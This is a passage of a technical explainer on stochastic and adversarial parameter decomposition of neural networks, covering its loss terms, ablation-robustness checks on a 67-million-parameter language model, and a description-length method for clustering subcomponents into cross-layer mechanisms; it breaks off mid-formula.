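# Whether clusters of learned network components recover real cross-layer mechanisms

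## What the components are and why they have to be grouped

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its parts, but it has never been obvious which parts to study. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and many neurons are often involved in the same computation. Attention heads and whole layers have the same problem. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods dating from January 2025, splits the network's weights into a sum of learned parts, few of which the network needs on any one input. In the more recent methods, each part sits inside a single weight matrix. Most interesting computations pass through several matrices, so the parts have to be grouped into clusters, and it is an open question whether these clusters match anything the network does.

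A neural network turns an input into an output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (the activations), multiplies it by one or more grids of numbers learned in training (the weight matrices), and at some point applies a nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each token position. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices together determine how strongly one position is influenced by another, and its value and output matrices determine what information that position receives. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately, with one matrix on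 the way in and one on the way out, which brings the total to six matrices per layer.

All of a network's weights can be written as a single long vector. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for mechanisms among vectors of the same length. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single direction in the space of all weights implements this fact, though it may involve neurons scattered over several layers. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on a prompt that draws on the fact. On a prompt about something else, one could shrink the weights to zero along that direction without changing the output.

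Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that weights can have no effect on a given input for ordinary reasons. The activations may contain nothing along the direction that the weights read, so the product is zero. Or the weights may feed a neuron that ReLU holds at zero. The approach depends on this happening often, because a network that used all of its mechanisms to the same extent on every input would have no separable parts to find.

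### Four properties

A component is a part of the whole weight vector that someone puts forward as one mechanism. Braun and colleagues wanted components to be faithful to the weights, few in use at a time, and simple. The 2026 paper adds a demand about removal, which makes four:

- Parameter-faithful: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimal: on any one input, as few components as possible matter to the output.
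- Mechanistically faithful: every set of components that includes the ones that matter on an input is enough to compute the output on that input.
- Simple: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Components must be parameter-faithful because they could otherwise belong to a different network that behaves the same way. They must also be simple, or the entire network could count as a single component.

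The word "every" in the definition of mechanistic faithfulness matters because removing all the unneeded components together is not a sufficient test. If two components push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both would appear unneeded in a test that only removed them together, but Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

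These demands conflict. A description that uses fewer parts usually reproduces the output a little less accurately, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer parts.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition, step by step

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set out the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), SPD for short. It starts by writing each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

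$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$$

A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors. It measures how much of the direction $V$ is present in the incoming activations and writes that amount along the direction $U$, and it can do nothing else. The number $C$ of subcomponents may exceed the number of rows or columns of the matrix. That leaves room for superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. A first loss term, the mean squared difference over all $N$ weights, pulls the sum towards the original:

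$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j}-\sum_{c}U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2$$

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Choosing among them requires knowing which subcomponents matter on which inputs, and testing every combination of removals on every input is infeasible. SPD therefore trains a tiny MLP for each subcomponent, alongside the subcomponents themselves, to predict its causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1. The MLP's only input is a number measuring how strongly the current activations align with $V$. If $g$ is 0, the prediction is that the subcomponent can be scaled down by any amount without changing the output. If $g$ is 1, the prediction is that it must stay whole, and if $g$ is 0.95, that it can be scaled down by up to five percent.

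SPD then puts the claims to the test. It draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

which always lands between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 ends up anywhere from absent to fully present. The network runs with the masked matrices $W'$, and a loss compares its output with that of the untouched network:

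$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\,|\,W'(x,r^{(s)})),\, f(x\,|\,W)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, and $S$ is the number of random draws. One draw per training step was enough. Because masking every matrix at once is noisy, SPD also uses a layerwise version of this loss that masks one matrix at a time.

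So far the predictor has an easy way out: claim importance 1 for everything, so that nothing ever changes. The minimality loss closes it off by charging for importance,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g_c^l(x)|^p, \qquad p>0$$

and the full objective is a weighted sum of the four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}$$

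The minimality term pushes every subcomponent's importance down, and the reconstruction terms push it back up where the network needs that subcomponent. Backpropagation also adjusts the vectors $U$ and $V$ to reduce these losses, so the subcomponents themselves shift towards ones that the network doesn't need on most inputs.

### The masks on a small matrix

Take a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second, and suppose that whatever leaves the matrix is the network's output:

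$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=A+B,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 0) the output is (2, 0), and only $A$ contributes to it. A good predictor gives $A$ importance 1 and $B$ importance 0. The mask on $A$ is then 1, and suppose the mask on $B$ is drawn as 0.4. The masked matrix has 2 and 1.2 on its diagonal, and the output is still (2, 0), as it would be for any other draw. On the input (1, 1) the correct output is (2, 3). If the predictor still gave $B$ importance 0, the same draw would produce (2, 1.2), and the squared error of 3.24 would raise the predicted importance of $B$.

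It is fair to ask why SPD bothers with random amounts when it could just delete the pieces that the predictor calls unimportant. A cheat on the same matrix shows why. Let the training data consist of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and consider

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank one and by itself correctly sends (1, 1) to (2, 3). A cheating decomposition could therefore use four pieces, $A$, $B$, $T$ and $-T$, which add up to $W$. It would label $A$ important on (1, 0), $B$ on (0, 1) and $T$ on (1, 1), and would never label $-T$ important. Every input would then need one piece, whereas the plain split into $A$ and $B$ needs two on (1, 1). If SPD only deleted unimportant pieces, the cheat would reconstruct every output exactly and beat the plain split on minimality.

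Random masks expose the false split. On the input (1, 1), with the masks for $A$ and $B$ at 0.5 and the mask for $-T$ at 0.2, it outputs (2.6, 3.9). Its squared error averages 13/6, or about 2.2, over all draws, while the true split has zero error on every draw.

Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument at full scale. Their example has a separate component for every data point in the training set, tuned to give the right output on that point alone, plus one component that is never important and makes the total come out right. These components form a lookup table that reproduces the network perfectly on the training data but would be useless on new inputs, and one could build it without looking inside the network. The requirement that unneeded components be harmless in any combination rules it out.

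### What VPD adds

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps this scheme and fixes weaknesses that appeared in the move from toy networks to language models.

One problem is that random masks are a weak test. In the cheat above, the average squared error on (1, 1) was about 2.2, but the worst mask (both $A$ and $B$ fully on, $-T$ off) doubles the output to (4, 6), for an error of 13. Random draws will soon find that mask when there are only two numbers and four pieces, but they may never come near the worst case when there are tens of thousands of pieces. VPD therefore runs a second optimiser that uses gradient ascent to search for the values of $r$ that damage the output most, and trains the decomposition against those masks as well as random ones. The masks can differ from one token position to the next.

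An unlimited adversary would be too harsh, though. In a network that computes in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. The adversary could keep every circuit whose noise is positive and remove every circuit whose noise is negative, which would make a decomposition that most people would accept fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalize systematic faults, not failures that depend on such finely tuned choices, so at evaluation the adversary has to make the same choices for all the texts in a batch. They say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

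Another weakness is that a rank-one matrix can still do two jobs. Sometimes the matrices for unrelated circuits add up to something that is itself rank one; in one theoretical model, eight circuits at a time collapse in this way. The minimality loss gives no reason to pull them apart, since one piece or another is in use just as often either way. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use:

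$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2(1+s_c^l),\qquad s_c^l=\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}^l|^p$$

where $b$ runs over the $B$ texts in a batch and $t$ over the $T$ token positions. Take eight positions in all. A piece with importance 1 at four of them costs $4\log_2 5$, about 9.3, before the division by $BT$. Two pieces with two positions each cost $4\log_2 3$ together, about 6.3. The old penalty charges 4 in both cases. This matters a good deal for grouping, because clustering can only join pieces. If a subcomponent arrives with two jobs in it, no choice of clusters will separate them, and Bushnaq and colleagues did see signs of such pieces in some decompositions, usually with one job for strongly positive alignment with $V$ and another for strongly negative.

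The remaining addition deals with whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. For each matrix VPD defines a remainder,

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$$

so that the parts add up to the original weights exactly and not just approximately. The remainder can have any rank, which would make it a fine place to hide a real computation. VPD fixes its importance at zero on every input, lets the random and adversarial masks scale it at will, and adds a penalty on its size. Training then minimises five weighted terms together: the output error under adversarial masks, the output error under random masks, the charge for importance, the frequency penalty and the penalty on the remainder.

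VPD also replaces SPD's many tiny predictors with one transformer that takes the input activations of every matrix, at every position, and predicts all the importances together. The SPD paper had suggested that deciding whether a piece matters may take information from later layers. The importances are still predictions, so anyone who groups pieces by when they matter is relying on this transformer's output.

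VPD decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a lay account from the interpretability company where half of the paper's eight authors work, reports that this produced about 10,000 subcomponents. On average, 205 of them matter at any one token position.

### Why grouping became a separate step

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), did not need clusters because it learned whole-network components from the start, each of which could span every layer. This takes a lot of memory because each component is as large as the network. Braun and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a network of $N$ weights would require storing roughly $N^2$ numbers.

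The VPD network's 24 matrices hold about 28 million weights, and VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. If each one covered the whole network, together they would take 1.1 trillion numbers. Because each is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, they take about 121 million. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix, for example, takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

SPD achieves that saving by confining each piece to one matrix. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, guydar explains that the pieces are called "subcomponents" in reference to APD's components, which span the whole network, and that SPD finds the pieces within layers and leaves joining them for later.

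Subcomponents have to be grouped to recover mechanisms. The fact about the sky may be spread across four layers, and no single subcomponent can hold it. Even within one matrix, a mechanism may need more than rank one. For example, a matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged takes two rank-one pieces to build. Many different pairs would work equally well, and neither piece means much without the other. Grouping subcomponents is formally easy, but knowing which ones to group is hard. Each subcomponent is already a vector in the space of all weights, with zeros in every other matrix, so we can add any set of them together and call the sum a component.

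Grouping was not a problem in the SPD paper because Bushnaq and colleagues worked on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. They identified the groups directly and wrote that networks without a known answer would need a proper clustering algorithm. The VPD paper gives one in an appendix. The algorithm merges subcomponents when doing so shortens a description of what the network used. But the VPD paper found single subcomponents interpretable enough without clustering, used the clusters "only rarely", and did not tune the algorithm's main setting with much care. Most of its results are therefore about single subcomponents.

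### What a cluster would have to be

The test that shaped the subcomponents can't also choose the clusters, because any grouping of subcomponents that pass it would pass too. Suppose a cluster matters on an input whenever any of its members does. On an input where the cluster doesn't matter, none of its members matters either. Scaling the whole cluster down scales all of them down by the same factor, which is one of the masks the subcomponents already have to withstand. As Bushnaq and colleagues note in passing, if vectors can be removed in any combination, their sum can be removed too.

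So if the 10,000 pieces pass the test for mechanistic faithfulness, random pairs of them also pass, and the pairs still add up to the original weights. Any grouping therefore preserves two of the four properties, parameter-faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness, and only minimality and simplicity can distinguish a good grouping from a bad one. These two conflict, because larger clusters mean that fewer components are in use but each is more complex. According to the VPD paper, nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component is.

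A mechanism does one job, and the network uses it on only some inputs. Suppose a cluster $K$ contains subcomponents from several matrices, and their sum is $\theta_K$. For $K$ to be a mechanism, scaling $\theta_K$ by any factor from 0 to 1 must leave the output unchanged wherever the network does not need the job done. Wherever it does, every member of $K$ should matter. If part of $K$ regularly matters without the rest, the cluster has combined two mechanisms or included a subcomponent that does not belong. No subcomponent outside $K$ should be part of the same job. The members must also work together. One may write a direction that another reads two layers later, a query piece and a key piece may jointly set the attention, or several pieces may add up to one transformation that later layers use as a whole.

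Co-activation, which means mattering on the same inputs, cannot show whether the members of a group meet the requirement that they work together. A component that helps close brackets and one that tracks indentation may both matter throughout a file of computer code without interacting. Grouping components by when they matter would put these two together. Testing whether they belong together requires intervening on one and measuring whether the other's contribution changes.

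A plausible label does not help with this, because it mostly reports when a piece is in use. To label each of VPD's subcomponents, a language model looked at up to 30 stretches of text on which the subcomponent mattered, along with statistics on the tokens involved, and wrote about eight words. The labels can be wrong even about when a piece is in use. Two query subcomponents in the network's second layer tend to fire just after the first token of a text, which the automatic labels seem to have missed, according to the VPD paper. Even if the labels were always right, the bracket piece and the indentation piece would share the accurate label "computer code", as would any other pieces active in the same files. The components of the lookup table have nothing to do with how the network works, yet they would have the clearest labels of all, each naming the single input on which the component fires.

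Whether a cluster recovers a real mechanism depends first on whether the network has such mechanisms, and even one team's accounts differ in tone on this. Goodfire's summary says that if components add up to the network, are simple, matter rarely and preserve its behaviour, we are justified in being confident that they are real computational structure. The paper calls components with these four properties strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but adds in a footnote that one would first have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. The designer of a toy network often knows what its parts are, but nobody knows this for a language model. Importance may well come in degrees, with no sharp line between the parts a language model uses on an input and the parts it doesn't. A cluster could then roughly meet every requirement above on most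 inputs, and there might be no further fact about whether it is the mechanism.

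## Checking the subcomponents before grouping them

A cluster is a sum of subcomponents, so it inherits their flaws. VPD's clustering algorithm works from predicted importances and never runs the network. If the predictor gives a subcomponent importance 0 on half the inputs where the network uses it, the algorithm may well group it with the wrong partners, and the mistake won't be visible in the resulting clusters. It therefore makes sense to check the subcomponents first. The 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is a good example because they published the results of several such checks, including unfavorable ones.

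### Counting the pieces

VPD decomposed 24 matrices, leaving out the ones that turn tokens into activations and back. It started with 9,728 subcomponents in each layer, or 38,912 in all. By the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance over the data was above one millionth. At an average token position, 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero, which is 2.1% of the live ones.

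The number of live pieces depends on the cutoff. In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens, which gave between 6,500 and 7,000 live pieces in the same decomposition.

The number of live pieces also varies widely between layers. The first layer has 3,709, the third 1,943 and the fourth 3,472, but the second has only 848, of which about 19 are in use at a typical position. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the second layer's MLP. Its pieces interfere with each other at the neurons far more than those in the other MLPs, by a rough measure, and they call its decomposition "somewhat pathological". Averages over the whole network hide this problem, and clusters that include pieces from that MLP deserve less trust.

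### Running the network on the needed pieces alone

The most direct check is to keep only the subcomponents that the predictor rates as important and see how well the network still predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. Every row below except the first leaves out the remainder matrices, the part of the weights that the subcomponents do not cover.

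| What stays in the network | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

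The last column expresses each loss as the percentage of training the original network had completed when it had the same loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means that the network with only its needed pieces predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps.

That result is less bad than it sounds because the measure is very uneven. The loss hardly moves near the end of training, so a rise from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the measure by 17.6 percentage points, while a rise from 2.94 to 2.95 lowers it by half a point. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the correct next token gets, on a geometric average, about 79% of the probability it got before. The only published comparison that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It had 16 million entries,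 replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%. They point out that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

Dropping every importance below 0.1 in the table adds only 0.01 to the loss, so one can probably ignore these small values when deciding which subcomponents to cluster together. More troubling, the loss rises as more of the supposedly unneeded material is removed, from 2.72 with all of it present to 2.84 with random amounts and 2.94 with none. If those subcomponents were truly unneeded, the three losses would be the same. Each may contribute very little, but together they reduce the loss, and an account built only from the important subcomponents will miss that contribution.

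A better score in the lower rows would be only limited evidence that the subcomponents are mechanistically faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that they could get almost perfect reconstruction there by training for it, because the subcomponents would learn to give the right answer when exactly the chosen ones are on. They don't train for it, and they treat the adversarial test as the main indicator of mechanistic faithfulness.

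All these numbers also concern the final output, whereas a cross-layer mechanism has to pass something from one layer to the next. Under random masks, the mean squared error in the network's internal activations is 0.41. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another version to match those activations, which reduced the error only to 0.33, so VPD does about as well here as training for this directly. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want a perfect match, because that would mean reproducing noise that doesn't affect the output.

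### Searching for the worst ablation

In the adversarial test, an optimiser searches for the most damaging masks that the predicted importances allow. The score is the KL divergence between the masked and original networks' next-token predictions, over a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
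| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that a token drawn from the original model's predictions keeps, on a geometric average, about 44% of its former probability. That is substantial damage, though text generated under such masks isn't complete nonsense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score about 8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277 is 10.8, and the original's own uncertainty accounts for roughly 2.7 of that). After 160 steps, the masked network does far worse than such blind guessing, even though the optimiser has only scaled down pieces that the network supposedly didn't need.

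Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial training partly because, without it, an adversary could find masks that were worse than random, which their definition of faithfulness doesn't permit. Based on these figures, VPD makes such masks harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

An importance of 0 therefore means only that scaling the piece down by a random amount, while also scaling down the other unneeded pieces by random amounts, usually does limited harm. The piece may still be doing something that another piece happens to offset, in which case both may be missing from the clusters where they belong. If pieces pass the test for mechanistic faithfulness, any grouping of them passes too, but the test these pieces passed used a fairly weak search for harmful ways to scale them down.

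A report that a decomposition is robust should give the number of steps the adversary took, since 20 steps and 320 steps lead to opposite verdicts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest lowering the optimiser's learning rate as the number of steps increases, so that the two multiplied together stay near 2. They also start a new adversary for every evaluation batch. The training adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the next and takes only three steps on each. It could get stuck on harmless masks, which would make the training loss look better than it should.

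### Is full robustness the right demand?

Bushnaq and colleagues would like better numbers than these, but they don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible ablation, because networks that compute in superposition are noisy. Two of them, Linsefors and Bushnaq, had studied this noise in theory in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025). They found that the main source of error in their construction was signals leaking from active circuits into inactive ones.

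An adversary could greatly amplify such noise even when nothing is wrong with the decomposition. As a rough example, suppose 10,000 idle pieces each randomly push some output number up or down by a small amount ε. The pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100ε, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. An adversary who can choose anew at every token position removes all the pieces that push down. About 5,000 upward pushes remain, for a total of about 5,000ε, which is fifty times the original noise.

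The objection to an unlimited adversary is sound, but it doesn't explain the numbers in the table very well, because the adversary used there was limited. It had to use one setting per piece across the whole batch of 65,536 token positions. On the assumptions above, each piece pushes up at about half of those positions and down at the other half, so the adversary can exploit only the slight surplus in one direction. The surplus averages about 0.8ε/256 per piece, where 256 is the square root of 65,536. Keeping the 5,000 pieces with an upward surplus gives an average push of about 16ε, which is less than the original noise.

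This model is crude, because real noise isn't independent across positions and passes through several nonlinear layers. But noise that pushes the same way at thousands of positions is close to the systematic faults that the adversary is supposed to penalize. One could learn more by applying the masks that the adversary found on one batch to new texts. The decomposition has a real fault if the damage remains, but if it disappears, the adversary was exploiting accidents of the batch.

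Some of the damage might also come from testing the pieces separately. If two pieces form one component, only their joint removal needs to be harmless, but the adversary can remove one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary and don't know how much it matters. Repeating the search with a single mask for each finished cluster would give some idea of how much damage comes from separate testing.

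As a fallback, they propose asking which ablations a person would realistically perform and whether any of them is likely to be among the harmful ones. That seems reasonable for someone who switches off one cluster at a time and doesn't search for harmful ablations. It is less reassuring for someone who uses an optimiser to find the smallest set of pieces that still produces some behaviour, because an optimiser can find ablations that random choices would almost never produce.

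In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call unwanted interactions of this sort a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining single examples to understanding a model more broadly. They had studied single examples largely to avoid the problem. A cluster is supposed to be one mechanism on every input where it appears, so anyone who proposes one can't avoid the problem that way. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that the inactive circuits are somewhat involved in the computation, and that a description without them is "mostly" faithful. They suspect that a much more robust decomposition is achievable.

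### One made-up component per datapoint

Even if robustness to ablation in any combination is too much to ask, checking only that the important components reproduce the output is not enough, because a lookup table would pass. For each datapoint $x$, the table has a made-up component $\theta_x$ with $f(x\,|\,\theta_x)=f(x\,|\,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the original weight vector, and one extra component makes the sum equal $\theta$. It scores better on this check than VPD's decomposition, which needs 205 components per position and still loses accuracy.

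A network with a single weight illustrates the trick. Suppose the network computes $3x$ and the data are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The component for each input is the recorded output divided by the input, so all 1,000 components equal 3. The extra component must then be −2,997 for the components to sum to the network's weight of 3. On the input 7, the component for 7 gives the correct output, 21.

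If the unneeded components can be present in any amount, switching on the component for 8 as well makes the weight 6 and the output 42. Switching on half of the extra component makes the weight about −1,500. The weight averages 3 under random masks, but a typical draw is off by more than 800. The true decomposition has one component, equal to 3, which is always important, so no permitted mask can affect it.

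Ablation in any combination also gives something positive in return. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that matter on $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set that matters on $x_2$. Since the extra members of $S_2$ are harmless on $x_1$,

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. Explanations of single inputs can then be put together into an explanation of many. In the lookup table, the union of two explanations computes $6x$ and is wrong on both inputs. A cluster is a statement about many inputs at once, so it depends on this property more than a single-prompt explanation does.

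A full lookup table fails even under random masks, but a milder version is a greater danger to clustering. Suppose a mechanism needs two rank-one pieces, and a decomposition replaces them with fifty narrow ones, each fitted to a particular kind of input and only one of them labelled important at a time. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. An algorithm that joins pieces by co-activation would not group the fifty, because no two of them would ever be in use together.

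Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, small networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs, the number of live units grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split subcomponents just because more are available.

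A second comparison gives only limited evidence that VPD's subcomponents split less than transcoder units do. Between a small and a large transcoder, 57.0% of the small one's units had several near matches in the large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and subcomponents from different VPD runs are generally not very similar.

### Pieces that already mix mechanisms

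The opposite fault is a subcomponent that does too much. Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't prevent this, and a construction in *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) shows why. The network stores many small circuits and uses exactly one of them on each input. The neurons in each layer form blocks, and the input includes labels for two of them, $a$ and $b$. The data starts in block $a$. On the way to the next layer, the network adds a huge negative number to every block except $b$, so ReLU sets all the others to zero and the result ends up in $b$. The next layer sends it back to $a$ in the same way, and so on. Every pair of blocks has its own weights and is therefore its own circuit.

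Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. They fall into groups of eight that share the same origin or target neurons. Take the eight circuits that start in block $a$, with one neuron per block to keep things simple. The circuit from $a$ to $b$ needs the rank-one matrix $w_{ab}\,e_b e_a^\top$, where $w_{ab}$ is a weight and $e_a$ is the vector with a 1 at neuron $a$ and zeros elsewhere. The sum over all eight is

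$$\sum_{b=1}^{8} w_{ab}\,e_b e_a^\top=\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{8} w_{ab}\,e_b\Big)e_a^\top$$

which is again the product of two vectors and so has rank one. It writes to all eight targets whenever it runs, but the network silences seven of them. A decomposition can therefore cover the matrix with eight pieces where there should be 64, and every test so far will approve. The eight pieces add up to the weights, and exactly one is needed on each input.

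The importance penalty is the same for eight mixed pieces as for 64 separate ones, so the frequency penalty has to distinguish between them. If the network uses all 64 circuits equally often, splitting each mixed piece into eight lowers the frequency penalty, before averaging over positions, by about three per use, since $\log_2 8=3$. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mostly by trial and error, but they offer a rationale based on description length. A rounding error in a piece does damage every time the piece is used, so the number of digits needed to store the piece grows with the logarithm of its frequency.

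Minimizing the penalty alone would keep splitting components until they formed the lookup table. In the single-weight example, the penalty on the real component would be nearly ten times that on the thousand made-up ones. The adversarial and random masks have to prevent this splitting. They allow the split into 64 because an idle circuit in Gibson's network has no effect, whether or not it is present.

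Clustering can't separate circuits that are already mixed within a piece. Suppose eight mixed pieces cover each of two successive matrices in the ping-pong network. If the pieces in the first matrix are grouped by block $a$ and those in the second by block $b$, the 16 pieces can form at most 16 clusters, which is too few to represent 64 circuits. If the pieces in both matrices are grouped by $a$, each piece in the first has one partner in the second that is in use on exactly the same inputs. The clustering algorithm would then find eight perfectly matched pairs that span two layers, but each pair would contain eight unrelated circuits.

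The only remedy for a piece that does several jobs is to decompose again. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a frequency penalty half as strong as the importance penalty, and report that too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer pieces that each do more jobs. Existing pieces are worth checking for different behavior when their alignment with $V$ is positive and when it is negative, though the answer may not be obvious. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' automatic labels describe one value-matrix piece in the second layer as positive on function words and negative on content words. That could be two mechanisms sharing a matrix, or one mechanism that distinguishes the two kinds of word. Deciding between these would require checking whether the same later pieces use both signals.

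## Grouping by shortest description

Every grouping of the subcomponents adds up to the same weights and withstands the same ablations, so a method for choosing between groupings has to trade minimality against simplicity. In an appendix to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues do this with a single score, measured roughly in bits. The score is based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here the data are lists of the parts the network needed at each token position. Larger groups make these lists shorter, but each entry then stands for more subcomponents.

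### Scoring a grouping

The score takes four steps to compute:

1. Round every causal importance to 0 or 1. Anything above 0.01 becomes 1.
2. Call a group active at a token position if at least one of its members has a 1 there.
3. Count the positions at which each group is active. Call this count $s_i$ for group $i$.
4. Add up the following cost over all $k$ groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\big)$$

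Here $r_i$ is the total rank of group $i$ across all the matrices it touches, so a group of three rank-one pieces from three different matrices has rank 3. The user chooses $\alpha$.

The two terms come from imagining two people who receive the description. The first already has the full list of groups and wants to know which ones were active across a whole dataset. Naming one entry in a list of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits, or 10 bits for a list of 1,024. Sending the list also takes bits, but only once, so Bushnaq and colleagues leave that out. The second person receives the description of a single position and has no list, so the message must include the matrices themselves, and it grows with their rank. Bushnaq and colleagues care about the first person because explanations of different inputs are easier to combine when the same components keep coming up, and about the second because a computation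 is probably harder to understand when there is more of it.

A small example shows the two terms pulling against each other. Take four rank-one pieces and six token positions. A and B are both active at the first four positions, C is active only at the fifth, and D only at the sixth. With $\alpha=1$ the costs are:

| Grouping | Cost of naming groups | Cost of rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 | 30 |
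| A and B together | 6 × 1.58 = 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| A and B together, C and D together | 6 × 1 = 6 | 12 | 18 |
| All four together | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Joining A and B shortens the description. The rank term stays at 10, because A and B are always active together, and the term for naming groups is halved. But the grouping with the shortest description also joins C and D, which are never active at the same position. The same problem occurs in larger examples, as shown below.

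The rule in step 2 can overstate how often a group matters. Two pieces that exactly cancel each other would be unimportant as a single component, but under the rule the pair is active wherever either piece is. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the rule is somewhat conservative.

The cutoff in step 1 is also questionable. It counts a piece with importance 0.02 as much as one with importance 1, even though discarding all importances below 0.1 barely changes the 67-million-parameter model's loss. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated report by Mayner hosted by Goodfire, tested several cutoffs on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. It scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Clustering by co-activation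 scored 0.99 with unrounded importances, 0.98 with a cutoff of 0.1, and 0.76 with a cutoff of 0.01.

The size of that last drop is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference from the unrounded version runs from −0.68 to 0. Mayner also fixed the number of clusters at the correct value and didn't use the description-length objective. Still, trying a cutoff of 0.1 as well takes little extra work, and a cluster that appears only at 0.01 probably depends on very weak importances.

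### Merging pairs

There are far too many ways to group 10,000 pieces to score them all, so the algorithm builds a grouping up from nothing. Each subcomponent starts in a group of its own. At every step the algorithm works out, for each pair of groups, how much the total cost would change if it merged them. With two terms collected, Bushnaq and colleagues' formula for this change is

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta\mathcal{L}={}&(s_\Sigma-s_i-s_j)\log_2\tfrac{k-1}{k}\\&+s_{i,j}\log_2(k-1)-(s_i+s_j)\log_2 k\\&+\alpha\,(s_{i,j}\,r_{i,j}-s_i r_i-s_j r_j)\end{aligned}$$

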